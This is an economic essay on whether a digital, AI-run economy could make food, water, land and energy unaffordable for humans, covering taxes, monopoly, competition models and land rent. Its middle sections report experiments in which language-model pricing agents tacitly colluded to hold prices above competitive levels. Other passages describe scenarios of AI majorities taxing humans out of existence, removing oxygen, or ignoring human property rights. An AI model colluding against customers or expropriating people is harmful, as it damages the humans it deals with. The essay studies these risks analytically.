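Respect for property can even make a squeeze harder to undo. A government might cap food prices to rescue humans, but a cap limits what sellers may charge for their own goods. Digital owners who fear similar limits on their own property could object to the cap more strongly than to the squeeze.

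Retired digital minds would have a reason to support laws against monopoly, because they would also have to buy electricity and hardware and might worry that suppliers who had learned to exploit captive human customers would exploit them next. But they could cope with expensive electricity much better than humans could cope with expensive food. An emulation can halve its electricity use by running at about half speed, and would experience less time per calendar year as a result. Humans can't slow down their need for food in the same way. Digital retirees are also much less natural allies for humans on the price of food than on the price of electricity, because they don't buy food.

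### Taxes that only humans can't afford

Taxes are an intermediate case, because they are compulsory like confiscation but apply to everybody like a market price. In an online exchange about whether AIs would respect human property, one participant imagined that the AIs might be radical followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax the value of land. His flat could hold several hundred server racks, and he didn't see how he could pay a tax based on its value for that use. He also wondered about a tax on atoms, since the carbon in his body would earn the AI economy nothing.

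His opponent replied that humans could hold shares in the growing companies, and that the gains would outpace a land tax unless land was especially scarce. The first participant then predicted that eight trillion AIs who did all the work would outvote eight billion humans who did none, and would raise taxes until humans died out. His opponent answered that others could then do the same to those AIs. He added that a group may choose not to take from another even when it could gain by doing so, and gave the Amish as an example of a small group that the majority leaves in peace. He thought secure property rights last when nobody can be sure who will hold power later, provided that owners also dislike risk or gain a lot from investment and trade. The first participant asked how much risk aversion, and how much gain, this would take, but neither of them had a number.

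Whether voters would fear being the next target depends largely on what the law taxes. Suppose it charges $100 a year for each server rack that a space could hold. A flat with room for 250 racks would owe $25,000, which is the reference person's entire income. A retired digital mind that shared one rack with 999 others would owe ten cents. It could vote for this tax without that fear, because it will never need a flat.

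A digital majority might also have a good reason to vote for raising prices. If the government shared out the proceeds equally, with a thousand digital minds for each human, every resident would receive about $25 a year from these two sources. A human would pay $25,000 and get $25 back. That $25 would more than cover the living costs of a digital mind whose hardware rents for $20 a year. The payments would stop once humans ran out of money, but the land would then be available for server racks.

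Other taxes would frighten digital owners too. A heavy tax on savings would hurt retired AIs as much as retired humans, so the fear of being next should do a lot to deter it. A land tax would also alarm digital owners who held land. Suppose a plot earns $30,000 a year in rent, which makes it worth $600,000 at a 5% return. A permanent tax of 80% of the rent would leave the owner $6,000 a year and reduce the plot's value to $120,000. Every landowner would lose four fifths of the land's value as soon as the law passed, so digital landowners would have a strong reason to oppose it. But there might be few of them outside the emulation cities of Hanson's scenario.

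Salib and Goldstein offer a more hopeful comparison with foreign companies and non-citizens. These groups usually can't vote where they do business, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Salib and Goldstein suggest this is because extortionate taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The Mongols seem to have reasoned similarly. According to Assadi, they planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The Chinese were worth more as taxpayers because they farmed the land, but retired humans would have only their savings to offer. They could threaten to move their savings to another country, which gives a government some reason to tax savings lightly, but they would still have to live somewhere, and a land tax would apply there.

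### What would make a squeeze damage trust?

Digital owners would take more notice of a squeeze if they lost money themselves. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans from imprisoned debtors and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. If digital lenders held mortgages on human homes, a squeeze that caused mass defaults would cost them money too. But they might treat the defaults as ordinary credit risk and charge humans higher interest, which would make the squeeze worse.

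Unequal prices for the same good would also be easy to notice. If a power company charged human households twice what it charged a data centre next door, any digital customer could see that the company was willing to single out a group. A markup on food would be harder to notice, because food has no digital buyers whose price could be compared with what humans pay. An outsider would have to know a baker's costs to tell a markup on bread from a rise in the price of wheat.

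A broken promise would be the clearest signal, as it was when Jackson broke the treaties. Humans could use this by buying necessities in advance. At a 5% return, the reference person could pay a supplier $100,000 today for a permanent right to $5,000 worth of necessities a year at current prices. The contract would specify the quantities of food, water and energy, so the supplier would owe the same quantities even if prices later doubled. The supplier could avoid delivering them only by breaking the contract, and everyone else with a long-term contract would have reason to care whether the courts allowed that.

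The supplier would need enough farmland and generating capacity of its own to keep its promise when costs rose, since even an honest supplier could go bankrupt if it had to buy wheat at the higher price. The contract also would not protect the person from a tax on their home.

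## Would competition among digital suppliers keep prices near cost?

A rise in the price of bread sets no precedent that would frighten other owners, so humans would have to rely mainly on competition between sellers to keep necessities cheap. Suppose two bakers each charge $3 a loaf, each can make one more loaf for $2, and customers don't care whose bread they eat. Each baker sells 1,000 loaves a day and clears $1,000. If one cuts her price to $2.90, she sells all 2,000 loaves and clears $1,800. The other now sells nothing, so he does better to charge $2.80. They keep undercutting each other for the same reason until the price is close to $2, when another cut would leave almost no profit.

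Economists call this Bertrand competition. The bakers need no goodwill towards their customers, so the argument also applies to digital suppliers who are indifferent to humans. But it assumes that each baker can bake enough for the whole town, that customers compare prices, and that neither baker expects the other to respond to a price cut before it has paid off. Competition also only brings the price down to cost, so it doesn't protect customers if cost rises because digital industry will pay more for the wheat field.

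### How fast could a rival appear?

Human firms can take years to recruit and train skilled staff, so customers may wait a long time for a second supplier. In Hanson's emulation economy, a new water company could rent a hundred copies of an excellent water engineer in an afternoon, for little more than the cost of the hardware. An established company couldn't keep rivals out by hiring all the good engineers, unless it bought the exclusive right to copy them.

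Copying skilled digital workers doesn't make wheat grow faster, though. If a crop takes four months from sowing to harvest, an economy that doubles every month grows sixteenfold before a new farm sells anything. Pipes, wells and permits may be slow too. So a rival would rarely have to wait long for skill, but shortages of almost anything else could still cause a long delay.

### What fixed costs do to the price

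A new water company also has costs that don't depend on how much it sells, such as drilling a well. F is the yearly total of these costs. If two identical companies undercut each other until their prices fall to running cost, neither earns back F. A company that foresees this stays out, and the first one remains the only seller.

More firms can survive if they compete less fiercely. In the model of Antoine Augustin Cournot, another French mathematician, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. Let c be the cost of one more unit, and suppose buyers spend a fixed sum R a year whatever the price. With n equal firms, a firm that expands its output by 1% adds 1/n of a per cent to the total, which lowers the price by about the same percentage. An extra unit therefore brings the firm only P × (1 − 1/n), where P is the price. The firm stops expanding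 when this equals c, so

P = c × n/(n − 1)

The margin over running cost is then 1/n of each firm's revenue, and that revenue is R/n, so each firm has R/n² left to cover its fixed cost. New firms enter until this is only just enough:

n = √(R/F)

Fixed spending implies a price elasticity of demand of 1. For another elasticity e, the price is c × ne/(ne − 1), which rises as e falls. A lower elasticity also attracts more firms because each one earns more, but not enough to offset the higher price. In this table, R is what buyers would spend if the price equalled running cost, and the markup is measured over running cost.

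| R/F | Firms, elasticity 1 | Markup | Firms, elasticity 0.2 | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 225 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 11% | 24 | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 7 | 250% |

With a demand elasticity of 0.2, a market of five or fewer firms would have no stable price. However high the price rose, each firm would gain by producing a little less, until customers ran out of money or found a substitute.

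With free entry, these markups pay for the wells that the firms have drilled side by side, so no one gets rich from them. Customers still pay the markups, and in the bottom right-hand case they also buy 22% less water.

For goods that are easy to ship, the human market is big enough to make this a minor problem. If ten billion people spend $50 trillion a year on necessities, R/F is 10,000 even when each supplier has fixed costs of $5 billion a year. R/F can be much lower for goods delivered through pipes and wires. A town of 10,000 people who each spend $200 a year on water is a $2 million market, so R/F is only 4 if a waterworks has fixed costs of $500,000 a year. Governments today commonly regulate the price of piped water for this reason, but a digital legislature might not bother to.

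### What if entry costs rise while human spending stands still?

Humans eat about the same amount however fast the economy grows, while a supplier's fixed costs could rise with the price of capital. A $1 billion plant has to earn $50 million a year if its owner could get 5% elsewhere. In an economy where capital doubles every month, it has to earn about $8.3 billion a year, 166 times as much. That would cut R/F from 10,000 to 60 and, with an elasticity of 1, raise the markup from 1% to about 15%.

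The same return would raise the reference person's income from $25,000 to about $4 million a year, so a 15% markup on $5,000 of necessities would hardly matter. The markup would matter to someone whose savings earned much less than the digital economy did, for example because they were all in a house. If the cost of capital raised running costs as much as fixed costs, people would have to spend more on necessities, R would rise along with F, and the markup would stay about the same. Cheap digital labour would lower fixed costs, since much of the cost of starting a business today is the work of lawyers, designers and engineers. Entry therefore gets harder only where fixed costs are mostly capital, sites or permits, as they are for a waterworks.

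### A small market for an old drug

In August 2015 Vyera Pharmaceuticals, a company founded by Martin Shkreli, bought the American rights to Daraprim and raised its list price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that mainly harms people with weakened immune systems. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022), a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), buyers could hardly refuse to pay because the drug's active ingredient was the only approved treatment in the United States and patients whose brains are infected can die within a day. FDLI puts the average price after discounts at between $228 and $305 from 2016 to 2019, still at least 13 times the old list price. Some patients faced co-payments of up to $16,000, Fortune (2021) reported.

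The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, and the state of New York sued Vyera. Their *Redacted Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) describes how Vyera kept rivals out even though Daraprim had no patent. Vyera's executives had looked for a drug with few patients. A firm that wants to sell a generic version must test it against the original, so Vyera barred its distributors from selling tablets to generic makers, some of whom tried for more than a year to get enough. Vyera also signed an exclusive contract with the only maker approved to supply the active ingredient for the American market, and paid a second maker not to supply competitors. It paid distributors to withhold sales figures so that rivals couldn't tell how large the market was.

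The first generic version went on sale in March 2020, according to *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2021), an opinion from the New York federal court that heard the case. That was four years and seven months after the price rise. The court later found that Vyera's scheme had delayed generic entry by at least 18 months and brought in at least $64.6 million of excess profit, according to Midpage's summary of the judgment, *Federal Trade Commission v. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2022). Without the scheme, a rival might have appeared within about three years. According to the FTC, Judge Denise Cote banned Shkreli from the pharmaceutical industry for life in January 2022, and an appeals court upheld the ban and an order that he pay the $64.6 million.

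Rivals did enter the market, but the delay could ruin a customer who had no insurer. If the prices of all necessities rose thirteenfold and stayed there for as long as Daraprim's price stayed high, the reference person would pay $65,000 a year and have about $300,000 of their $500,000 left when the first rival arrived. If prices only doubled for that long, the extra spending would total about $23,000.

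Digital engineers could probably design a factory for a rival drug maker in a day, but they couldn't shorten the time a human body takes to absorb a test dose. Making more copies of the engineers also wouldn't get the rival an ingredient whose only maker had promised not to sell it. But drugs are an unusually hard case. A new bakery doesn't need samples of an existing bakery's bread, and it can buy flour from many suppliers.

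### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers already in the market may also decide not to undercut each other, even without talking. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, each may leave its price high.

Pricing software can learn to collude. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each choice pays in the long run. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price, and they answered a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again. Critics doubted that real firms would use such programs, because they took very long to train and a competitor could easily exploit them.

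Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed the training period by having language models set prices. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar but not identical products for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

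Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both. When the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers stopped the game at various points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more than with its original notes.

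A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 used GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average, with a median of 1.72. Even the competitive price was 47% above cost, because some customers preferred one seller's product and wouldn't switch over a small price difference. Digital suppliers could get a similar markup without collusion if humans became attached to particular brands of bread.

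Differences between sellers can break this kind of collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They told some agents to pursue long-term profit and others to consider only immediate profit, and they varied the number of sellers and the information available to each.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
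|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The difference in size between the two models didn't help customers. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

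The information agents receive about each other matters at least as much as the number of agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with two sellers of identical products, for which undercutting ought to be strongest. In one arrangement, each agent received the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round. The agents kept prices so high that customers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. In another, each agent received a summary of its own results, without its rival's prices, and revised its plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell close to cost, and customers got 95% of the gains.

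These experiments would be more worrying if new firms could have entered as profits rose, but each kept the number of sellers fixed. In the Cournot example with R/F at 100, a cartel that held the price at double the running cost would attract firms until there were 50, all of which would have to keep the price up. It is unclear how hard that would be. Five sellers failed to sustain collusion in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, but in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents with full price histories all settled at the highest price allowed. In another run, three such agents kept alternating between high prices and undercutting.

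It is harder to tell whether this happens outside laboratories. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits the idea that one ordinary competitor can disrupt the collusion. But petrol stations sell nearly the same product and post their prices on large signs, so rivals can monitor each other unusually easily. Keppo and colleagues say that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their own market left out many real complications.

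Digital sellers might also avoid competing by specialising in different goods. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that could sell several goods divided the market between them. One digital supplier might similarly sell only bread and another only water, leaving customers with one seller of each.

### Would speed make collusion easier?

A cartel member who secretly wants to cheat has to weigh a quick gain against the price war that follows. Take n equal sellers who share a profit. A cheat who undercuts the others gets all of it until they respond. Suppose they then drop their prices to cost for good, which is the kind of threat that Keppo and colleagues use in their theoretical model. Cheating pays only if the others take longer than about

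1/(n × r) years

to respond, where r is the annual rate of return on capital. With 100 sellers and a return of 5%, that is 73 days. Digital sellers could check each other's posted prices every second, so a cheat would lose far more than it gained.

A higher return makes sellers less patient, because money now is worth more than the same money later. If capital doubled every month, the threshold would fall to about ten and a half hours. Digital minds would still have plenty of time to respond, so although a rival could enter quickly, a cartel could also punish it quickly.

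But this calculation shows only that a hundred sellers could keep a high price once they had one, not that they would ever reach it. The five agents in the experiment didn't reach one. The calculation also doesn't apply when sellers can hide their discounts. A bakery that offered lower prices privately to a few thousand households might escape notice for longer than 73 days.

### Copies of one mind as cartel members

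Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If one of those people is the best pricing manager in the world, rival bakeries might all rent copies of her. Each copy could then reason that the others will probably decide as she does. If she cuts her price, they will likely cut theirs and every bakery will earn less, so she has reason to keep it high. Ordinary rivals can't rely on this argument, because one may cut its price while the other doesn't.

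The experiments by Fish and colleagues give this idea some support, since the sellers ran on the same model and raised prices without an agreement. But the agents weren't told that they faced copies, so the result can't have depended on reasoning about copies. Copies who work for rival owners may also want different things even if they think alike. When Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than the other and earned more. An owner who noticed this would have a reason to give her copy the more aggressive instructions.

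Every seller would also have to use the same manager. If 90% of bakeries used her, the chance that five randomly chosen bakeries all used her would be about 59%. For a hundred bakeries, it would be less than one in 30,000. Even one bakery with a different kind of manager might bring prices down, given the effect of mixing algorithms in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. Copies are therefore most dangerous in markets that already have few sellers.

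This worry is also in tension with Hanson's argument that competition between copies will push down wages. If copies of one lawyer can't conspire to keep up her wage, copies of one pricing manager may find it just as hard to keep up the price of bread. But a billion lawyers would have to hold out for higher wages, while a town might have only three bakeries, so emulations could earn very low wages and still charge humans high prices.

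### Is one defector enough?

A single seller who sold at cost would end a squeeze if it could serve everybody. But a seller who only wants profit has no reason to go that low. If the cartel charges $6 for a loaf that costs $2 to make, a rival can take every customer by charging $5.99.

Bichler and colleagues observed this in a run where two differently designed agents could see each other's prices. In the final 100 rounds, one agent stayed at the highest price allowed. The other matched it two thirds of the time, undercut it by one small step the rest of the time, and took 66% of the profit. Customers gained almost nothing, since the two sellers together still earned 98% of what a monopolist would. In another run, a simple learning program that could see the prices of its rival, a language model, undercut it and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped charging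 its high price, and prices fell to about half the maximum, still above the competitive level.

So a profit-seeking defector helps mainly if others follow it and keep undercutting. In the three-seller runs that mixed the two designs, the agents repeatedly tried to take the market from each other, and prices ended close to cost. Each setup was also run only once, but the results fit the story of the bakers.

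A generous digital owner could do better by selling at cost from the start. This would take much less generosity than giving food away, because cost already includes the normal return on capital. The owner would give up only the markup and could continue indefinitely. But if the owner's farm could feed only 1% of the population, everyone else would still pay the cartel's price unless the owner could get more land.

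The 10,000 people in the town with the expensive water could supply themselves without relying on a generous owner. They could set up a cooperative, hire digital engineers at the going wage and sell themselves water at a price that just covered its costs. With one waterworks instead of seven, there would be only one set of fixed costs, so at an elasticity of 0.2 the price would be about 26% above running cost instead of 250%. If the $500,000 of annual fixed cost were a 5% return on capital, the cooperative would have to raise $10 million, or $1,000 per person, which is 0.2% of what the reference person owns. A rival might try to bankrupt it by temporarily charging very low prices, but the members would get the cheap water themselves, and they could agree in advance to keep paying the cooperative.

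This protects against markups better than hoping that digital sellers will compete, as long as humans still have some capital and act before a squeeze uses it up. Its weak point, which Vyera exploited, is access to supplies. A cooperative can't pump water if a competitor owns the only source, or mill flour if every wheat farm has promised its crop to someone else.

### A different price for every customer

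The discussion so far has assumed that a seller charges all customers the same price. A baker who raises that price to get more from rich customers loses some poor ones. If she had a digital specialist for each customer, at $20 a year each, she could instead charge each customer the most they would pay. Airlines have begun to move in this direction. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, although this alone doesn't mean that two passengers see different prices for the same seat.

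The reference person would give up nearly everything they have for necessities, so a monopolist could charge them $25,000 a year for a $5,000 basket and take their whole income. It might charge a poor neighbour only $5,100, because a customer who starves pays nothing. Personalised prices would therefore drain the wealth of people who had some, but they could kill fewer people than a single high price that the poor couldn't afford.

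When sellers compete, personal prices can help customers. A bakery that charges everyone the same price has to cut it for all its existing customers to win one new one. If it can make private offers, it can offer a lower price to the reference person alone. A rival whose costs are $5,000 gains by offering the basket at $24,000, another gains by offering it at $23,000, and the bidding continues as it did between the two bakers. Private offers also make it harder for a cartel to notice cheating. Bichler and colleagues found that, in a version of their market with slightly different products, hiding rivals' prices from the agents roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

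But the customer has to receive the rival offers and be willing to switch. A digital specialist would pick out someone who has bought from the same shop for thirty years and never looks elsewhere, and charge them more. The obvious defence is for customers to hire a digital mind too. If the seller's specialist costs $20 a year, a buying agent of similar skill should cost about the same, and the reference person could easily afford one. It would compare offers all day and could buy for a whole street at once, which would also make it hard to charge neighbours different prices. It couldn't do much about the price of water, though, if only one pipe reached the house.

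### Could someone own the air?

One participant in an early online discussion of humans living among robots worried that anyone who got enforceable property rights in air could charge whatever people were able to pay. He also imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and lets things burn. They might subsidise oxygen for the ten billion humans already alive, but newcomers who needed it would have to pay the market price.

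Nobody can charge for air today because nobody can stop other people from breathing it. The AIs' vote would change that by making humans buy oxygen in tanks or through a pipe into a sealed house. Competition among suppliers would come too late to prevent the vote and would affect only the price of oxygen afterwards.

Undercutting would work badly for a house with one oxygen pipe, because the people inside could go without oxygen for only a few minutes while they looked for another supplier. In the Cournot model, if the elasticity of demand is 0.01, there is no stable price unless there are more than 100 sellers. Storage would help a great deal, because a household with a month's oxygen in tanks could refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one.

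The digital voters could also protect their machines more cheaply by filling their own buildings with nitrogen instead of removing oxygen from the atmosphere. If they did remove it and kept their promise to subsidise everyone already alive, the reference person would breathe for free, but their children would have to pay.

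## Could necessities become dear without anyone intending it?

Competition between bakers brings the price of bread down to the cost of supplying it, which includes the rent of the wheat field. Suppose a field grows enough food for ten people. The farmer spends $9,000 a year on seed, machinery and digital labour and pays the landowner $1,000, so the food costs $1,000 a person. A solar company then offers the landowner $41,000 a year for the field. The farmer must match that offer to keep the field, which raises her total costs to $50,000 and the price of food to $5,000 a person.

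She earns no markup at either price. If she charged $4,000 a person out of kindness, she would lose $10,000 a year. A farmer who owned her field would be worse off by the same amount than if she let it to the solar company. More farmers wouldn't help, because they would all have to pay the same rent. Under perfect competition,

price of one person's food = c + R/n

where c is the cost of everything except land, R is the rent of the field and n is the number of people it feeds. Competition can't reduce R, which depends on what the solar company would pay.

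If food was $1,000 of the reference person's $5,000 of necessities, their necessities now cost $9,000 a year. That leaves $16,000 of their income, so they are worse off but can still afford food.

Digital companies might not get much farmland this way. If the price elasticity of demand for food is 0.2, people buy about 28% less food when its price rises to five times its original level. If yields stay the same, humans keep 72% of the fields but pay five times as much for the crops. People with money would barely eat less, but someone who already spent everything on food could buy only a fifth as much.

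### Land and energy as the bottleneck

Could digital companies really come to offer forty times what wheat growers pay? Barnett gives a reason to think so in his argument that wages may fall below subsistence. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as factories, and W is land, which stands for anything that investment can't expand. Doubling labour, capital and land would double output. But nobody can double the land, so doubling the other two raises output by less than double, and each worker produces less.

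Barnett doesn't give values for the exponents. If c is 0.1, landowners receive a tenth of all income. A thousandfold increase in both labour and capital then raises output about 500-fold, and the rent on each plot of land rises by the same factor. Wages and the return on capital both fall by half. The reference person earns no wage, but their capital would earn 2.5% instead of 5% while the land that feeds them became far more expensive.

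Better technology could restore wages. If A also doubled, wages and the return on capital would return to their original levels, but rents would have risen a thousandfold. General growth like this helps people pay for land but also makes others willing to pay more for it.

Barnett expects technology to stay ahead for a while, perhaps many years, after AGI arrives. He doesn't think that can last forever, because productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the number of AIs keeps growing and wages fall towards the cost of running the cheapest worker. In an economy of humans alone, starvation would stop that fall by reducing the number of workers. But AIs that need less energy than a human could keep working at wages too low for humans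 to survive on.

His odds of one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 are guesses about wages alone and don't come from the formula. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare, though he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth to expropriation or revolution. Expensive land is a separate danger for people who live on investments, and the harm depends on what they have invested in.

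### Which prices would rise?

Some people in Silicon Valley expect AGI to make everything cheap. Korinek (2024) replies in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that relative prices are what matter, and when one good becomes cheaper relative to another, the other becomes relatively more expensive. He thinks computers, robots and human labour could become relatively cheap while housing, energy and food become relatively expensive.

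Korinek sorts goods by whether the economy can make more of what goes into them. An advanced Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 when he was writing, but he was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years, because factories can make more chips. The amount of land on Earth, however, is fixed. Energy and raw materials are in between, since people get better at extracting them but the supply is limited.

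A relative price can rise without hurting anybody. Suppose a loaf and an hour of a robot's work both cost $3, and the price of the robot's hour then falls to three cents. A loaf now costs a hundred hours of robot work. If the reference person's $25,000 came from farmland, they could buy as much bread as before, but if it came from hiring out robots, they would earn only $250 a year unless they bought more robots. So Korinek's change in relative prices squeezes only people whose income comes from whatever has become cheap.

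Korinek's basic formula for an economy with AGI leaves out land. Output depends on capital and the combined labour of humans and machines, all the machines can be reproduced, and growth has no fixed limit. He brings land back when he discusses scarcity. The two accounts are consistent if the economy grows for a long time before land or energy limits it, and food needn't become expensive during that period.

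*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a stage at which autonomous AIs own capital and build an economy beside the human one, which shrinks to a vanishing share of the whole. The two economies might then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals on a finite planet, and capable AIs might respond by ignoring human property rights. However, the AIs could also pay for what they needed. A company that can rent the field for $41,000 has less reason to seize it, but the ten people who ate from it could go hungry either way.

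### Could suppliers stop making food for humans?

Kulveit and colleagues describe another route to absolute disempowerment, in which humans can't meet basic needs. If humans command an ever smaller share of resources, producers might stop making goods that use a lot of land or energy and switch to more profitable products for AIs. Supply chains that humans need could then fall into disrepair. They expect this to happen unevenly, with costs rising first and some necessities later becoming effectively unavailable. Cognitive work would still be cheap, so people might have unlimited entertainment in virtual worlds while struggling to buy food.

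A smaller share of spending isn't enough to cause this, though. Even if the rest of the economy grows a thousandfold, a flour mill that needs $10 million of sales a year closes only if its customers spend less than that or if its site and equipment, like the wheat field, would earn more in another use.

Shared infrastructure is more vulnerable. Suppose a road costs $10 million a year to maintain, and households and companies each pay half. If the companies move to digital cities and stop using the road, the households have to pay twice as much or let it decay. Humans could pay the same price for flour and still find it harder to get it delivered.

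*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. It is hard to predict how that progress would affect food prices, because the AIs that compete for farmland could also invent ways to grow more on it.

### What could hold the rent down?

High rents give people a reason to find more land or use less of it. Korinek gives the example of skyscrapers, which builders invented because city land was expensive. He also expects better access to energy, perhaps through nuclear fusion, and thinks machines may eventually settle beyond the Earth.

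The same thing could happen with food. Suppose an indoor farm can feed the same ten people from a tenth of the ground, but costs $39,000 a year to run, before rent, instead of $9,000. No one would build it while the field rents for $1,000. Once the rent passes about $33,300, the indoor farm is cheaper. At a rent of $41,000, it cuts the price of food from $5,000 to $4,310 a person. If the rent reached $1 million, food would cost about $13,900 a person with the indoor farm and $100,900 without it.

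Invention could prevent most of the price increase, but the rest could still be more than many people can afford. An indoor farm, for example, lights its crops with electricity that digital companies also want, so the cost of power may offset the savings on land.

A stronger reassurance is that digital companies can often go somewhere else. Solar panels don't need fertile soil. If the solar company could rent equally sunny desert for $500 a year and would have to spend another $3,000 a year on a longer power line, it would never pay more than $3,500 a year for the wheat field. Food would then rise only to $1,250 a person. Once the spare desert is full, the company's alternative is the next cheapest place, which might be the sea floor or orbit, so it would be willing to pay more for the field.

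A higher rent can put a farmer out of business when her lease ends. Her customers will still need food, but a new kind of farm may take years to design and build, or months if digital engineers work very fast.

### Song's condition for rising rents

Cheap computing could either raise or lower the amount that people have left to spend on land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, gives a condition for when scarcity rent rises. His model has three goods. Machines make the first, and its price falls as automation improves. The second is in fixed supply, like land. The third is an ordinary good in which everybody measures prices, and producers also use it up to make the automated good. Total scarcity rent is

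p × S = (β/γ) × (M − q × X)

where p is the price of land, S is the amount of land, and M is the total supply of the ordinary good. X is the quantity of the automated good and q is its price. The weights β and γ describe how much people care about land and about the ordinary good.

This follows from Song's assumption that everybody divides spending between land and the ordinary good in the fixed ratio β to γ. People consume whatever part of the ordinary good doesn't go into automated production, so spending on land must be β/γ times that remainder. Rent therefore rises exactly when total spending on the automated good, q × X, falls.

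Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people begin by spending 40 on the automated good. Its price then halves.

| How buyers respond | Spending on the automated good | Spending on land |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 40 | 60 |
| They buy the same amount | 20 | 80 |
| They buy twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| They buy three times as much | 60 | 40 |

Song shows that in an economy of identical people, whether rent rises depends on how quickly they tire of the automated good. If doubling the quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, people spend less on the good as it gets cheaper, and rent rises. If the value falls by less than half, they spend more on it and rent falls. For example, people who have seen enough films would spend the savings on land, while minds that could always use more computing would spend even more on computing.

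This suggests that a digital majority with an endless appetite for computing would make land cheaper. But that is true in Song's model only because producers don't use land to make the automated good. Real data centres and solar farms occupy land, so companies would need more of it if people spent more on computing. This surprising result is therefore the one we can trust least if digital industry competes with farming for land.

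Song's assumption about preferences also leaves out starvation. People in his model can always manage with less land, and they cut their use of it in proportion to its price. Human demand for food is much less flexible. He also assumes competitive pricing and only one scarce good, and he acknowledges that new construction, migration, credit or politics could change the results. His numerical experiments simulate the model and use no data from a real economy.

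The paper is a preprint. Song states that he used generative AI extensively, including for the algebra, simulation code and drafting, and that someone must still finish checking all the proofs by hand before submission. The rent formula can be confirmed in a few lines by adding up everybody's spending. The proof that the economy has one stable set of prices is more complicated, so it deserves more caution until somebody has checked it.

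### Who receives the rent?

The solar company's $41,000 goes to the landowner, who may well be human. If humans own most of the Earth's surface outside the digital cities, as in Hanson's scenario, high rents transfer money from digital companies to humans as a group. But some humans would become very rich while others couldn't afford to eat.

Song has a formula for how much of the scarce good each owner ends up using. Once spending on the automated good is settled,

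share of land used = (1 − δ) × μ + δ × ε

where μ is the owner's share of purchasing power before land rent, ε is the owner's share of the land, and δ is the fraction of the remaining spending that goes on land. Suppose δ is a half and humans have 1% of the purchasing power. If they also own 60% of the land, they use 30.5% of it and let the rest to digital tenants. If they own no land, they use 0.5%. A tiny share of total wealth therefore needn't mean a tiny share of the fields, provided humans still own fields.

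The formula also gives a reason to be careful with land reform. Suppose a human has 10% of the purchasing power and 90% of the land, and a digital investor has the opposite. With δ at a half, each uses half of the land. If a government divided ownership of the land equally between them, the human would use 30% of it and the investor 70%. The human would lose much of the land that had offset the investor's greater purchasing power, even though equal plots for every mind may sound fair.

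The economist Angus Deaton used a simpler test of who gains when he studied rice prices in Thailand. He asked whether a household sells more rice than it buys. A small price rise helps net sellers and hurts net buyers, roughly in proportion to the difference between what they sell and what they buy. A family that grows ten sacks and eats four gains when rice gets more expensive, while a family that grows two and eats four loses.

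The test also works for land. The wheat field initially rents for $1,000 a year, so each of the ten people it feeds indirectly pays $100 of that rent. If one of them owned a tenth of the field, they would also receive $100. When the rent rises to $41,000, that person pays $4,000 more for food and receives $4,000 more in rent, so they are as well off as before. At the initial rent and a 5% return, a tenth of the field costs $2,000, less than half a per cent of what the reference person owns.

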